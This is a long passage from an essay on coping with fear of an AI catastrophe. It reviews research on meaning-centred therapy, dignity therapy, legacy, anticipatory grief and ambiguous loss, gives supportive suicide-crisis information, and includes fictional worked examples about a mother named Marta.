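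The wish to hasten death can also ease. In a Canadian study published in 1999, 168 dying patients rated their will to live twice a day. On average, a patient's largest change within 24 hours was about a third of the scale. In Breitbart's 2018 trial, the wish to hasten death fell more with meaning-centred therapy than with usual care.

Expecting an AI catastrophe is not a reason for suicide. Nobody knows that one will happen, and, as Ruby noted, depression makes predictions gloomier. Treatment for depression can work whether or not the forecast is right. Most people who live through a suicidal crisis do not later die by suicide.

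Anyone who is thinking about suicide should get help at once, by calling the emergency services if they are in immediate danger. In the United States and Canada people can call or text 988 at any hour, and in the United Kingdom and Ireland they can call Samaritans on 116 123. Other countries have their own crisis lines. It also helps to tell someone nearby and not to stay alone. People don't need to settle any argument about AI before asking for help, and a doctor can help them without having an opinion on it.

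### Therapy for fear of a shared danger

The New York and Toronto trials enrolled people because they had cancer, not because they feared a danger that threatened everyone. During the COVID-19 pandemic, experienced clinicians suggested in Psychiatric Times that therapists could use the same ideas with people facing isolation and loss, since the pandemic had cut so many of them off from their sources of meaning. The clinicians did not test this on people distressed by the pandemic.

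Breitbart's group has also adapted the therapy for relatives caring for someone with cancer, whose position is closer to that of people who describe AI risk as watching over a dying loved one. Applebaum, Walsh and colleagues (2026) report in *Meaning-Centered Psychotherapy for Cancer Caregivers* that the seven-session therapy improved carers' sense of meaning and spiritual wellbeing in a pilot trial. They are planning a larger trial at several hospitals to test whether it works.

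In 2023, a Swedish team published a small trial of online cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to change unhelpful thoughts and habits, for distress about climate change. Thirty people received eight weeks of therapy, while 30 others were on a waiting list. The treated group ended up less depressed and stressed. This suggests that treatment can reduce distress about a real global danger even while the danger remains. But the therapy was not about meaning, and comparison with a waiting list can't show how much of the improvement came simply from having help. Marco and colleagues designed their Spanish trial to compare meaning-centred and cognitive behavioural therapy directly, in people who had finished treatment for cancer.

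### The four sources when everyone may die

Some of Breitbart's exercises assume that other people will outlive the patient.

The trials measured how patients felt, so they can't confirm Frankl's philosophical claim that meaning is always there to find. Someone who shares Ruby's dislike of comforting falsehoods might suspect the therapist of offering one. But most of the exercises don't depend on the claim, because they ask people to recall things that happened or to say what they care about.

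The experiential source of meaning transfers best to an expected AI catastrophe. Marta, the tester of AI models who puts the chance of a catastrophe at 80%, can enjoy a cold swim or her son's terrible jokes whatever happens in ten years. Unlike most of the patients, she isn't too breathless or nauseous to enjoy them. Love is more complicated, because her son is both her best reason to get up in the morning and the person she fears for most.

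Work within the creative source of meaning differs in when it benefits people. A nurse who eases somebody's pain tonight has done something worthwhile even if the world ends in a decade. The value of planting oaks for timber, or of starting on a cure that will take 40 years, depends on people being alive decades from now.

If a long project matters only when humanity survives, it keeps a fifth of its expected value at Marta's p(doom) of 80% and nine tenths at 10%. Long projects would therefore remain nearly as worthwhile as before for most of the researchers in the AI Impacts survey. Even at 80%, a project may be worth doing if it would do a great deal of good.

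The danger also gives Marta work she finds meaningful, testing models to help prevent it. If that work became her only source of meaning, one bad week of news could take away both her hope and her purpose. The therapists' advice to cultivate several sources and switch between them would suit her well.

The attitudinal source of meaning doesn't depend on anyone surviving, because a person can face the end with courage and kindness even if nobody will remember it. But Frankl applied this only to unavoidable suffering. If people can avoid the suffering, he wrote, the meaningful thing is to remove its cause, and he explicitly included political causes. Nobody has shown that an AI catastrophe is unavoidable. Someone who turns to facing it nobly when she could be writing to her representative or testing a model has misapplied Frankl. His idea would help her more when she can do nothing else that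 day and still has to live with the uncertainty.

About half of the historical source of meaning survives. No later event can change who raised Marta, the songs they taught her or the work she has already done. Frankl compared the past to a full granary, where whatever a person has done, loved or suffered is safe for good, even if nobody remembers it. Not everyone finds this consoling, and a person who wanted her work to be useful to later generations may find no consolation in it.

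In the other half of the exercise, patients describe what they would like to pass on. Most probably have a particular child or friend in mind. After a loss of control there might still be people to receive what Marta passes on, but in the outcome she fears most, her son dies when she does.

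## Dignity therapy, and legacy when there may be no one to inherit it

Breitbart's patients spend part of one session on what they would like to pass on. Harvey Chochinov, a psychiatrist at the University of Manitoba in Winnipeg, built dignity therapy around that subject. A therapist records a dying patient's answers to a set of questions, edits them into a readable document and gives it to the patient to leave to anyone they choose. Trials suggest that patients value this highly, though it relieves their distress less than one might hope. Someone who expects everybody to die at about the same time has a more basic problem with it, because they expect no one to be left to read the document.

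### What dying patients say about dignity

Chochinov became interested in dignity through research on why patients ask to die. In a JAMA interview, *Harvey Max Chochinov, MD, PhD, FRSC, discusses dignity-conserving care*, he recalls a study of Dutch doctors who had helped patients end their lives. The doctors cited loss of dignity more often than any other reason for the requests. People on both sides of the assisted dying debate used the word "dignity" to support their position, but he could find little research on what dying patients meant by it.

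His team therefore asked palliative care patients, most of them with end-stage cancer, what supported their dignity and what undermined it. *Dignity in the Terminally Ill*, the first of several papers under that title, sorts the answers into three groups. Some concerned the illness itself, such as pain, loss of independence and not knowing what death would be like. Others concerned the patient's own outlook and habits, such as keeping up normal routines or finding spiritual comfort. The rest concerned other people, including privacy, the staff's manner, the fear of being a burden, and worry about how their death would affect those left behind.

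Chochinov placed the wish to leave something behind in the second group. He calls it generativity, the psychologist Erik Erikson's term for the concern people develop, as they age, for the next generation.

Most dying patients keep their sense of dignity. Chochinov, Hack and colleagues (2002), in *Dignity in the Terminally Ill*, found that only 16 of 213 cancer patients with less than six months to live said loss of dignity was a great concern. Those 16 were more distressed, needed more help and had less will to live than the others. Chochinov, Krisjanson and colleagues (2006), in *Dignity in the Terminally Ill*, asked 211 patients which of 22 issues could affect their dignity. The most common answers, each chosen by 87%, were being treated without respect and feeling like a burden to others. But the only issue that predicted a patient's overall sense of dignity in their model was the feeling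 that life no longer had meaning or purpose.

Yudkowsky uses "dignity" very differently, to mean humanity's log odds of survival. A patient can have plenty of dignity in Chochinov's sense without improving her odds of survival.

### From the interview to the document

At the first meeting, which takes about half an hour, the therapist shows the patient nine questions and asks her to think about what she might want to say. They ask about:

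- her life history, and when she felt most alive
- what she wants her family to know and remember
- the most important roles she has had
- what she is proudest of
- what she still needs to say to the people she loves, or would like to say again
- her hopes for them
- what she has learned about life and would pass on
- any advice or instructions that would prepare them for the future
- anything else that belongs in a permanent record

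A few days later the therapist records an interview of about an hour, following the questions loosely. Somebody types out the recording word for word, and an editor turns it into a clear narrative. A patient might say, "We got the shop in, was it '71, no, '73, because Ann was a baby," and the document would read, "We bought the shop in 1973, when Ann was a baby." About four working days after the interview, the therapist reads the whole text aloud to the patient, who corrects mistakes and adds what is missing. The patient then decides who should have it.

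In the first study, 76% of the 100 patients said the therapy had heightened their sense of dignity, and 81% thought it had helped or would help their family. Later, 78% of the relatives who responded said the document had comforted them in their grief. The study had no comparison group.

In a few cases, relatives were unhappy with the document because the patient had been too ill to answer fully or the answers gave a distorted picture of him. Chochinov's team therefore advises against offering the therapy to confused patients. *Evaluating the impact of early dignity therapy on quality of life* argues for starting sooner with people who have brain tumours, since their illness can damage memory and the sense of self quite early.

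### The 2011 trial

Between 2005 and 2008 Chochinov's team tested the therapy in Winnipeg, Perth and New York on patients whose doctors expected them to live six months or less. *Effect of Dignity Therapy on Distress and End-of-Life Experience* (2011) reports the results. The team randomly assigned 165 patients to dignity therapy, 140 to standard palliative care and 136 to client-centred care. In client-centred care, a nurse met the patient as often as the dignity therapist did and for about as long, but kept the conversation to symptoms and treatment. Before the final questionnaires, 28 patients died, 85 became too ill to continue and two failed a test of memory and concentration, which left 326.

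The main outcomes were standard measures of distress, including depression, anxiety, spiritual wellbeing and the desire for death. None changed more in one group than in another. Patients also rated statements about their experience of the study on a five-point scale.

| | Dignity therapy | Client-centred care | Standard palliative care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression, before and after (lower is better) | 5.9, then 5.6 | 6.3, then 6.4 | 6.0, then 6.2 |
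| Quality of life, before and after (higher is better) | 6.5, then 6.4 | 6.3, then 6.6 | 6.3, then 6.3 |
| Survey: it was helpful to me | 4.2 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Survey: it improved my quality of life | 3.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Survey: it increased my sense of dignity | 3.5 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Survey: it has helped or will help my family | 3.9 | 3.3 | 3.2 |

Patients who had dignity therapy were more likely to say that it had improved their quality of life, but their ratings of their quality of life had not gone up. The researchers point out that few patients were distressed to begin with. Their will to live, for example, averaged about 9 out of 10 before the study started, so it could hardly rise. This is a good explanation for the depression scores but a weaker one for quality of life, which had plenty of room to improve.

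Patients may have given dignity therapy better ratings out of gratitude to a therapist who had listened to them. Those in standard care were also rating a study that had given them nothing extra, so client-centred care is the fairer comparison, and dignity therapy did better than that too. The standard scales may not measure whatever patients get from it.

Dropout may also have made the survey results look too favourable, if patients who disliked the therapy were more likely to leave. The paper reports no significant difference in dropout, but by its own figures 35% of dignity therapy patients dropped out, compared with 21% in each of the other two groups. The researchers knew of nobody who had withdrawn because the therapy upset them.

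### Later trials and reviews

If the first trial failed because its patients weren't distressed, the therapy should do better with patients who are, and there is some evidence that it does. In a Portuguese trial of 80 distressed patients, depression scores fell by about four points and anxiety scores by about three within days of the therapy. *Effects of dignity therapy on psychological distress and wellbeing* describes a trial of 68 patients, all with raised distress at the start. Distress stayed level in those who had dignity therapy and rose in those who didn't, and quality of life improved after the therapy.

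Other small trials were less encouraging. *The Present State of Existential Interventions Within Palliative Care* describes one with 45 patients in which the therapy did not reduce distress about dignity. *Spiritual Care in Serious Illness* reports a Kenyan trial in which a single session did not clearly improve quality of life, though anxiety improved moderately. The same review reports better results from versions that include the family. These improved patients' spiritual wellbeing, and one also reduced anxiety and depression among carers. In a pooled analysis of the nine randomised trials available by April 2021, the therapy reduced anxiety and depression but had no clear effect on dignity, hope, spiritual wellbeing or quality of life.

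Haneef and Abdullah (2024), in *Effects of Dignity Therapy for Palliative Care Patients and Family Caregivers*, reviewed eight trials and were more positive, concluding that the therapy improves quality of life and reduces depression and anxiety. But their tables list the favourable survey answers from the 2011 trial as its results for quality of life and depression, and leave out the scales that showed no difference.

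The largest trial, *Engaging Mortality* (Wilkie, Fitchett and colleagues, 2024), studied 579 cancer outpatients aged 55 or over at six American hospitals. All the hospitals began with usual care and switched to dignity therapy at different times, in random order. Chaplains led the therapy at three hospitals and nurses at the other three. The main outcome was a seven-item scale, running from 7 to 35, of how far patients' care had helped their sense of dignity and meaning. The average rose from 24.3 to 26.2 with dignity therapy and from 25.9 to 26.3 with usual care. After adjusting for the different starting points, the estimated benefit was 1.8 points, an effect size of 0.4. Chaplains and nurses did about equally well.

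Dignity therapy did not clearly help patients feel more prepared for death or feel that their life was complete, the benefits one might most expect from a legacy document. Most of these patients were still fairly active, and only about a quarter described themselves as terminally ill, so they may not have felt much need to prepare. Nobody has tested the therapy on healthy people who are frightened of AI, but they are more like these patients than like those in the 2011 trial.

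### If nobody is left to read it

Four of the nine questions assume that other people will live on: what the family should remember, what the patient hopes for them, what the patient has learned and wants to pass on, and how the family should prepare for the future. A 56-year-old woman in the 2011 trial mostly wanted her family to know that she was all right with dying and that they had to move on. She also said that the therapy "really helped me remember who I am", a benefit that doesn't depend on her family outliving her.

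Ruby lacks the comfort of expecting the people he cares about to live on after him. In *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, he quotes the end of his wife's letter to their infant daughter. The passage is close to what a patient might say in dignity therapy. His wife hopes to give the girl a good childhood and offers her, at the very least, "a house filled with love".

In dignity therapy, the reader outlives the writer. The mother who wrote this letter expects that she and her daughter may die together, perhaps before the girl is old enough to understand the letter. But she promises her daughter a childhood, and she can keep that promise before the girl learns to read.

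Samuel Scheffler's *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) examines how much of what we value depends on other people living after us. By "afterlife" the philosopher meant the continuing life of humanity on earth. In his doomsday scenario, you will live a normal lifespan, but an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after your death. Scheffler thought that most people would be appalled, even though their own lives would be no shorter, and that many projects would stop seeming worthwhile, such as searching for a cancer cure that was decades away.

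Part of the horror comes from the early deaths of everyone you love. To remove that part, Scheffler borrowed a second scenario from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which humans have become infertile and no baby has been born for more than 25 years. Nobody dies early, but the people now living will be the last. He still expected apathy and despair to spread, as they do in the novel, and to affect even activities with no obvious link to the future, such as reading literature.

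People know they will die and still find their work worth doing. Scheffler argued that if they would stop finding it worthwhile on learning that nobody would come after them, then in some respects the existence of future strangers matters more to them than their own survival or that of the people they love.

At least one person frightened of AI has reported something similar. The reader of Ozy Brennan's post who hoped to be remembered for his work wrote that he would concentrate on finishing it if he knew he had only a few years left, but that it all seemed "a bit pointless" if an AI was going to consume everything.

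### Replies to Scheffler

Susan Wolf, one of four philosophers who replied to Scheffler in the same book, accepted that people would be badly shaken but doubted that they would be right to lose heart. We already know that humanity will end some day. In the film *Annie Hall*, a boy stops doing his homework because the universe is expanding and will eventually break apart, and audiences laugh at him. Wolf argued that if a distant end doesn't make homework pointless, it is hard to see why a near one should. She thought that people in the infertile world would still have good reason to look after one another, and that artists and musicians could still give something to the living.

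The date of the end matters for slow projects such as the search for a cure, because a near end would make them worthless and a distant one wouldn't. Wolf's argument is much stronger for music and kindness, which do good immediately.

Harry Frankfurt thought Scheffler had exaggerated how much we would lose if humanity were ending. People value friendship, music and the pleasure of working on a hard problem for their own sake, and he saw no reason for these to lose their value then. Scheffler answered that things valuable for their own sake can still depend on their setting, as when a joke falls flat at a funeral.

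This is hard to settle by imagination. The people in Brennan's article expect superintelligence soon and still enjoy escape rooms and good whiskey, which seems to favour Frankfurt. But they aren't certain of extinction, as the people in Scheffler's conjecture are.

Seana Valentine Shiffrin asked whether people would mind losing the particular things they value or the fact that anybody values anything. Someone who minds losing the particular things would take little comfort in survivors who cared nothing for music or today's languages.

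Niko Kolodny, who edited the book, questioned the claim that the afterlife matters more to us than our own survival. Something can matter because we care about it in itself, or because other things we care about depend on it. Electricity matters more to a hospital ward than flowers do, but nobody cares about it more for its own sake. Scheffler's scenarios may show only that our projects depend on future people. A mother who accepted this could still choose to save her own child rather than ensure that strangers were born in the next century.

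### Going extinct and being extinct

Philosophers who write about extinction distinguish the process of going extinct, which includes the deaths, pain and fear of the people alive at the time, from the state of being extinct, in which no people exist. Some hold that all the harm lies in the process, because afterwards nobody exists to suffer. They would see nothing bad in an extinction that came about because everyone freely decided not to have children.

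Others also count the happiness, art and knowledge that will never exist. Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second ends human history.

Palliative care can help people through the process of extinction, because it routinely deals with pain, fear and parting. But it has no experience with a future in which no one is left. Dignity therapy helps patients with the thought of what comes after their death, but only because they have survivors.

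Scheffler's infertility scenario, in which no more children are born, adds a harm that people suffer before humanity ends. If knowing that they will be the last generation takes away their sense of purpose, that harms living people, so even someone who cares only about the living can take it seriously. A therapist could therefore help a client who is distressed about legacy without either of them deciding whether people who may never be born matter morally.

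Ruby counts the lost future as a loss in itself, which he calls "total astronomical waste". He writes that he hadn't thought he could feel much worse, but then he became a father. The thought of his daughter missing her adolescence hurt him in a way that the loss of future millennia had not. Feelings are a poor guide to moral importance, but a friend who wanted to comfort him would do better to ask about his daughter than about the lost future.

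Some people in the technology industry would regard intelligent machines as humanity's heirs. Even if an AI kept a copy of every letter ever written, that would be little comfort to a mother who was writing to her daughter.

### What is left of a legacy

A legacy can be given right away to people who are already alive. Chochinov's team tried a much shorter exercise than dignity therapy, in which a nurse asked patients what the staff needed to know about them as people to take the best care of them. The nurse wrote a paragraph or two, read it back and, if the patient agreed, put it in the medical record. Chochinov told JAMA that in about 90% of cases a member of staff learned something new about the patient, which could change how they treated the patient the same day. Chochinov also encourages patients to say what they have to say to their families in person, without waiting for the document.

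Good that somebody has already done can't be undone. If Ruby's daughter has eight happy years, no later event makes them unhappy. Frankl expressed this view by describing the past as a full granary. Thomas Nagel made a related argument in "The Absurd" (1971). If nothing we do now will matter in a million years, then by the same reasoning nothing that will be true in a million years matters now, including the fact that what we do now won't matter then.

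The permanence of the past is less comforting to people whose work was meant to lead to something later. A half-written dictionary will always have been half written, but its author wanted people to use it. Cruelty and neglect are also as permanent as kindness, which may be a reason to apologise to someone soon.

There may be heirs after all. The median researcher in the AI Impacts survey gave a 10% chance of extinction or something comparable, so on that estimate a will or a family history written today will most likely be read. Someone who writes neither because she expects nobody to be left risks leaving her children without either. If Ruby's daughter reads her mother's letter in 2045, at about 21, she may find it too gloomy about the world but be glad to have the rest.

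People have also prepared legacies without knowing whether anyone would survive to receive them. In the Warsaw Ghetto, the historian Emanuel Ringelblum led a group of about 60 people who collected diaries, posters, school essays and testimony. When the Germans began deporting the ghetto's inhabitants to be murdered, the group buried the archive in metal boxes and milk cans. Only three members survived the war. Searchers found one part of the archive in 1946, building workers found another in 1950, and historians still rely on both. Ringelblum's group could hope for readers outside Poland, while human extinction would leave no one to read an archive. But a loss of control over AI might leave people alive who badly want to know how their parents and grandparents had lived.

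### Marta, her father and the apple trees

Marta, the fictional tester of AI models who puts the chance of a catastrophe at 80%, wants to leave something to her six-year-old son. Her father is 76 and has spent fifty years growing old apple varieties that no shop sells. One autumn she shows him Chochinov's questions, and the following weekend she records him for an hour while the boy listens. She types out the recording, tidies the text and reads it back to him, and he corrects the name of a dog.

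That winter the three of them cut shoots from his best trees, and in early spring he teaches the other two to graft them onto dwarfing rootstocks, which keep a tree small and make it fruit early. They plant four trees in Marta's garden and give two to neighbours. The first apples should come in about three years.

| What happens | What the project gives |
|---|---|
| Extinction after ten years | The old man has told his story to people who wanted to hear it. The boy has known his grandfather well, and the family and neighbours have had about seven harvests. |
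| Loss of control, with people still alive | All of that, and the survivors have some fruit, a useful skill and a record of their family. |
| No catastrophe | All of that, and the son inherits the booklet and the varieties, which he can graft again when the trees grow old. |

Marta has also considered filling a sealed box with letters and photographs for her great-grandchildren, which would take about the same time. Suppose she values the afternoons and the next ten years' harvests at 40 points, whatever happens later. The booklet and the trees are worth another 60 if there is no catastrophe, 30 after a loss of control and nothing after extinction. The box is worth 150, 75 and nothing in the same three cases. She divides her 80% into 60% for extinction and 20% for loss of control.

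| | Apples and booklet | Sealed box |
|---|---|---|
| Marta's estimate: 60% extinction, 20% loss of control, 20% no catastrophe | 58 | 45 |
| A calmer estimate: 8% extinction, 2% loss of control, 90% no catastrophe | 95 | 137 |

The points are invented, and another family would choose different ones. With these points, the apples are the better choice for Marta, and the box is better for someone whose p(doom) is 10%. But a person who doesn't trust her own estimate may prefer the apples, because they are worth at least 40 points and the box may turn out to be worth nothing.

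If Marta has time for only half of the project this year, she should make the recording. A man of 76 has roughly an even chance of dying of ordinary causes within ten years, and she can still learn to graft from a neighbour.

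## Grieving before a loss

When Marta records her father's stories, she is partly preparing to lose him. Many relatives of dying patients begin to mourn before the death, which clinicians call anticipatory grief. People who expect an AI catastrophe describe something similar. Many clinicians used to think anticipatory grief made the later loss easier to bear.

### The soldier's wife

The Boston psychiatrist Erich Lindemann named anticipatory grief in his 1944 paper "Symptomatology and Management of Acute Grief". His 101 patients included relatives of people who had died in hospital, relatives of servicemen, and people bereaved by the 1942 Cocoanut Grove nightclub fire. He thought mourners had to loosen their tie to the dead person, get used to life without them and form new relationships. People who tried to avoid the pain usually took longer to do this.

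Lindemann was surprised to find some patients grieving for relatives who had gone to war but had not died. They became depressed, thought constantly about the absent man, pictured all the ways he might die and planned how they would manage afterwards. Lindemann thought this might soften the shock if news of his death came, but could do harm if he came home. A soldier just back from the front complained that his wife no longer loved him and wanted an immediate divorce. Lindemann concluded that she had done her grief work so thoroughly that she had freed herself from her husband, and that the couple would have to start again.

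He mentioned several such observations but described only this one, and the marriage may have been unhappy before the war. Anger is another possible explanation. In Time's *Marriage*, an article about American military wives, the psychiatrist Emanuel Tanay calls it natural to resent an absent husband, since you can't "feel loving toward the source of your depression". Some of the wives had longed for their husbands to return but greeted them coldly. A wife like that hasn't finished grieving, and her coldness may pass.

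### Whether early grief eases later grief

*Do we need to change our understanding of anticipatory grief in caregivers* (Nielsen, Neergaard and colleagues, 2016) reviewed studies published between 1990 and 2015 that had measured grief or preparedness in people caring for a dying adult. It covered 34 studies, most of which followed carers over time, according to *Anticipatory grief and experience of providing at-home palliative care among informal caregivers*. Carers who grieved intensely before the death tended to do worse afterwards, the opposite of what Lindemann's protective effect would predict. They were also more likely to have complicated grief, which stays severe and disrupts a person's life for a long time.

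This doesn't prove that early grief does harm. People who are prone to distress, or whose relationship with the patient is especially close or troubled, may suffer more both before and after the death. The questionnaires also mostly measure how much carers are suffering, which may not be the same as the work Lindemann had in mind. But the studies don't support the idea that people can do some of their grieving in advance.

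Being warned of a spouse's death doesn't seem to ease grief much. Researchers on a long-running American study of older couples interviewed 210 people who had lost a husband or wife. Those who had known the death was coming were no less depressed or angry afterwards than those whose spouse had died suddenly.

Some researchers now prefer the term "pre-loss grief", which doesn't imply that the grief serves a purpose. *Factors associated with pre-loss grief and preparedness in relatives* explains the change and distinguishes this grief from preparedness for the death, which has emotional, practical and intellectual sides. A husband may know what his wife's last days will probably be like, have chosen an undertaker and have told her what he needed to tell her. He may still be as sad as a husband who has done none of this. In the review by Nielsen and colleagues, carers who were better prepared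 did better after the death.

*The Relationship Between Pre-Loss Grief, Preparedness and Psychological Health Outcomes* (Schmidt, Kaiser and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 299 relatives of people with cancer. Relatives whose pre-loss grief was one standard deviation higher scored about 0.4 standard deviations higher on both depression and anxiety. Those who felt better prepared for the death had fewer physical complaints, but they weren't clearly less depressed or anxious. Preparation may therefore help mainly after the death. The survey questioned everyone only once, so it can't show whether grief made people depressed or depression made them grieve.

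Studies of dementia carers also link anticipatory grief with poor mental health. *Grief reactions in dementia carers* reports anticipatory grief in 47% to 71% of carers and complicated grief after the death in about 20%, though it rates the evidence as poor. Carers with more anticipatory grief were more depressed. *Anticipatory grief among caregivers of people living with dementia* (Rodriguez Colmenares, Alvarez and colleagues, 2026), a review of 30 articles, likewise treats it as a possible source of added distress for carers.

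Lindemann's more hopeful view still has supporters. *Anticipatory Grief Among Family Caregivers of Cancer Patients in Home Palliative Care* argues that grieving early can help carers prepare emotionally and find ways to cope. That may be true of some people, but the follow-up studies suggest it isn't true of most.

Uncertainty seems to make anticipatory grief worse. *The relationship between anticipatory grief and illness uncertainty among Chinese family caregivers* reports a survey of 254 people caring for relatives with advanced lung cancer. Those who felt less certain about the illness had more anticipatory grief, with a correlation of 0.58, so differences in uncertainty could account for about a third of the differences in grief. These carers at least knew which disease they were facing, while a person frightened of AI is also unsure whether the danger is real.

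The research on preparedness is less useful to someone who expects extinction. Preparation helps carers cope after a death, and extinction would leave no one to be bereaved. Preparation could still matter if the catastrophe came slowly, or if some people survived it.

### The dual process model

In 1999 the Dutch psychologists Margaret Stroebe and Henk Schut proposed the dual process model of bereavement, in which a mourner has two kinds of stress to deal with. One comes from the loss itself, which a widow faces when she looks at photographs, cries or longs for her husband. The other comes from the changes the death brings, such as having to learn to do the accounts, eat alone and find new company. People who cope well move back and forth between the two and take time off from both.

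Lindemann thought that avoiding the pain mostly hinders grieving. Stroebe and Schut thought that some avoidance was useful, and that trouble came when a person got stuck either confronting the loss or avoiding it. A widow might spend Sunday morning at the grave and the afternoon working out how to bleed a radiator, then watch a film without thinking about either.

A small earlier trial by Schut's group fits this idea. Widows, who tended to face their feelings already, gained more from counselling about practical problems, while widowers gained more from counselling about their feelings. In a larger trial, published in 2005, Katherine Shear and colleagues tested a treatment for complicated grief that drew on the same idea. Of the patients who received it, 51% improved substantially, compared with 28% of those who had a standard psychotherapy. The treatment had several parts, so the result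 can't show that moving back and forth between feelings and practical problems was what helped.

The five stages of grief (denial, anger, bargaining, depression and acceptance) are much better known but have weaker support. Elisabeth Kübler-Ross described them in 1969 after interviewing dying patients, and other people later applied them to the bereaved. When researchers at Yale followed 233 bereaved people, acceptance was the most common response even in the first months, and yearning was stronger than anger or depression. On average, disbelief, yearning, anger and depression peaked in roughly the expected order, but individuals didn't necessarily go through them in turn, and skipping one is no cause for worry.

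An essay by a writer named Sarah, which Ruby discusses in *A collection of approaches to confronting doom, and my thoughts on them*, shows this movement in someone frightened of AI. She says she lives in two worlds. In the slow one she has plenty of time, and it is fine to let a day slip by. In the fast one, AI will change everything within a few years. She can stand the fast world for minutes or hours before her mind snaps back, like a hand pulled out of ice water. She calls the slow world a form of denial but recommends it anyway. She thinks people trying to reduce the danger should work in the fast world but not live there.

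Ruby is uneasy about this because he distrusts anything that looks like avoidance. He would ask whether a person is putting her feelings aside for a while or trying to escape them altogether, and Stroebe and Schut would probably agree that the difference matters. He came across their model when he looked for mainstream advice on grief, and thought it loosely resembled his own approach. But he wants to feel sadness and enjoy a meal at the same time, whereas they expect people mostly to alternate between the two. Someone who finds Ruby's way exhausting could try alternating.

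### Ambiguous loss

In the 1970s the American family therapist Pauline Boss studied the wives of pilots who had gone missing in the Vietnam War. They had no body to bury, and their husbands might still come back. Boss called this ambiguous loss. She later applied the term to families of people with dementia, who are physically present but no longer quite the people their relatives knew.

Boss thought families of missing people were often stuck because the situation was unclear, not because something was wrong with them. Pressing a wife to accept that her husband was dead could make her feel disloyal, and pressing her to keep hoping could stop her from getting on with her life. Boss encouraged people to hold two thoughts at once, such as "he is probably dead, and maybe he isn't." A family might keep the missing man's photograph on the wall and let someone else sit in his chair.

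This suits a person who can't tell whether an AI catastrophe will happen. A mother could say both that her son may not grow up and that he may, and plan his birthday without deciding between them. But the families Boss described had already lost something. The pilot was not at home, and the woman with dementia no longer knew her daughter's name. The son is healthy and at home, so his mother has not lost him in either way. Her position is closer to that of the wives Lindemann described, whose husbands were still at the front, which makes it more important that she doesn't say goodbye too soon.

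### The future that people mourn

People who grieve about AI are mostly mourning a future. In *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, Ruby mourns his daughter's adolescence and the thousands of years he had hoped he and his family would live. A commenter who had hoped for the same long life asked whether there had been anything to lose. The commenter had fallen ill at 35, just as the news about AI turned frightening, and had panic attacks for months.

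The reader had come to think that the future Ruby was grieving for "was only ever a mirage", because extinction was always the likely outcome. In the reader's view, the progress that might have ended ageing could also kill everybody, and governments that struggle with ordinary problems were never going to manage that danger.

Ruby answered that when a coin has landed but nobody has looked at it, the right estimate for heads is still 50%. Likewise, he may have been right to hope even if humanity was doomed all along. He had also expected more time. Before the rapid progress in deep learning, it had seemed possible that people would have another fifty years to solve the technical problems and perhaps replace inadequate political institutions.

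This defends his hope as reasonable but doesn't show that the future he hoped for was ever within reach, and it may not need to. A woman who miscarries at eight weeks can grieve deeply for a child she had only begun to imagine, and her grief isn't a mistake just because many pregnancies end this way. The reader's argument may help more with anger, since it is harder to feel robbed of something one was never likely to get.

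The argument applies much better to the thousands of years than to Ruby's daughter. Nearly all children in rich countries reach adolescence, so her teenage years could only have been a mirage if a catastrophe within a few years of her birth had been close to certain from the start. The reader did think humanity was now on a path with a more than 99% chance of doom. Someone else in the discussion could justify only 90–95%, but said that nine-to-one odds already felt like "that's what's happening". A person who feels that way will grieve as if the loss were certain, even though by their own estimate the child has up to a one in ten chance of growing up. On the AI Impacts median of 10%, the child's chance is at least nine in ten.

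Grief for a damaged environment is the closest thing researchers have studied to grief over an expected AI catastrophe. In 2018 Ashlee Cunsolo and Neville Ellis described what they called ecological grief, drawing on their work with Inuit communities in northern Labrador and farmers in the Western Australian wheatbelt. The Inuit were losing the sea ice they travelled and hunted on, and some farmers felt they had failed when their topsoil blew away. Cunsolo and Ellis also included grief for losses that people expected but had not yet suffered.

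Unlike a hunter who misses the ice, someone who grieves about AI has no visible loss to point to, and her neighbours may think she is being silly rather than share her grief. Young people's distress about climate change is a little closer to her case. When Caroline Hickman and colleagues surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries in 2021, 56% agreed that humanity was doomed, and 45% said their feelings about climate change affected their daily lives. The survey didn't measure grief, and people can agree with a bleak statement without acting on it. But it suggests that mourning a future isn't limited to a few people who read about AI.

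### Gretta Duleba's advice

Gretta Duleba, who appears in Ozy Brennan's article, has worked as a relationship counsellor and has three children. In her 2023 essay "Another Way to Be Okay", she writes that she can barely breathe when she looks directly at the possibility that her children's lives will be cut short. She wrote the essay for people who already expect some kind of doom, from AI or anything else, and doesn't argue about whether they are right.

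She asks readers to separate what they can control from what they can't. Most people can do little about the danger as a whole, and there she recommends acceptance, which to her means seeing clearly how limited their role is and letting themselves grieve about it. She noticed that most guides to grieving deal with a person who has died and rely on memories and gratitude for the past, so someone who is losing a future needs a different approach. She suggests spending time with the grief, putting it aside to do other things, and coming back to it later, much like the alternation Stroebe and Schut describe.

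Duleba also tells people to keep striving for goals that stretch them a little, even if those goals have nothing to do with the danger. Her own work helping couples does nothing about AI but still gives her a sense of purpose. She points out that a bad year contains good hours and urges people not to be alone. Ruby thought she covered much the same ground as he did in less depth, and especially liked what she wrote about grieving.

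Her claim that people either grieve a big loss or numb themselves is probably too strong. In the American study of older couples, George Bonanno and colleagues found that nearly half of the widowed people they followed were never very distressed, and hardly any of those people broke down later. Lindemann did see delayed grief. One girl of 17, who had lost both parents and her boyfriend in the fire, seemed cheerful for two months and then became depressed in the tenth week. One of Duleba's readers wrote that he met the prospect of doom with a grand "whatever" and would still try to stop it if he could, and he may be numb or simply all right.

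Duleba ends with the fable of the ant, who stores food all summer, and the grasshopper, who sings and then starves. She thinks people should be a little more like the grasshopper, mixing work and play all the time instead of waiting decades for the reward. This is good advice for someone deciding whether to take a holiday this year, but it becomes dangerous if it leads them to give up a pension or a degree. Duleba also warns that it is too soon to give up on everything.

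### Withdrawing too soon

Lindemann's soldier shows the main danger of grieving for someone who is still alive. Suppose reading to her son at bedtime makes Marta cry, so she starts leaving it to a babysitter and tells herself she is learning to let go.

| What happens | If she pulls away from him | If she stays close |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies at about the same time | They have had fewer good years, and she has no bereavement to prepare for | They have had the good years |
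| He dies and she lives on | She will probably grieve as much, and may regret the distance | She grieves, and has the memories |
| Neither dies | He has grown up with a distant mother | He has grown up with a close one |

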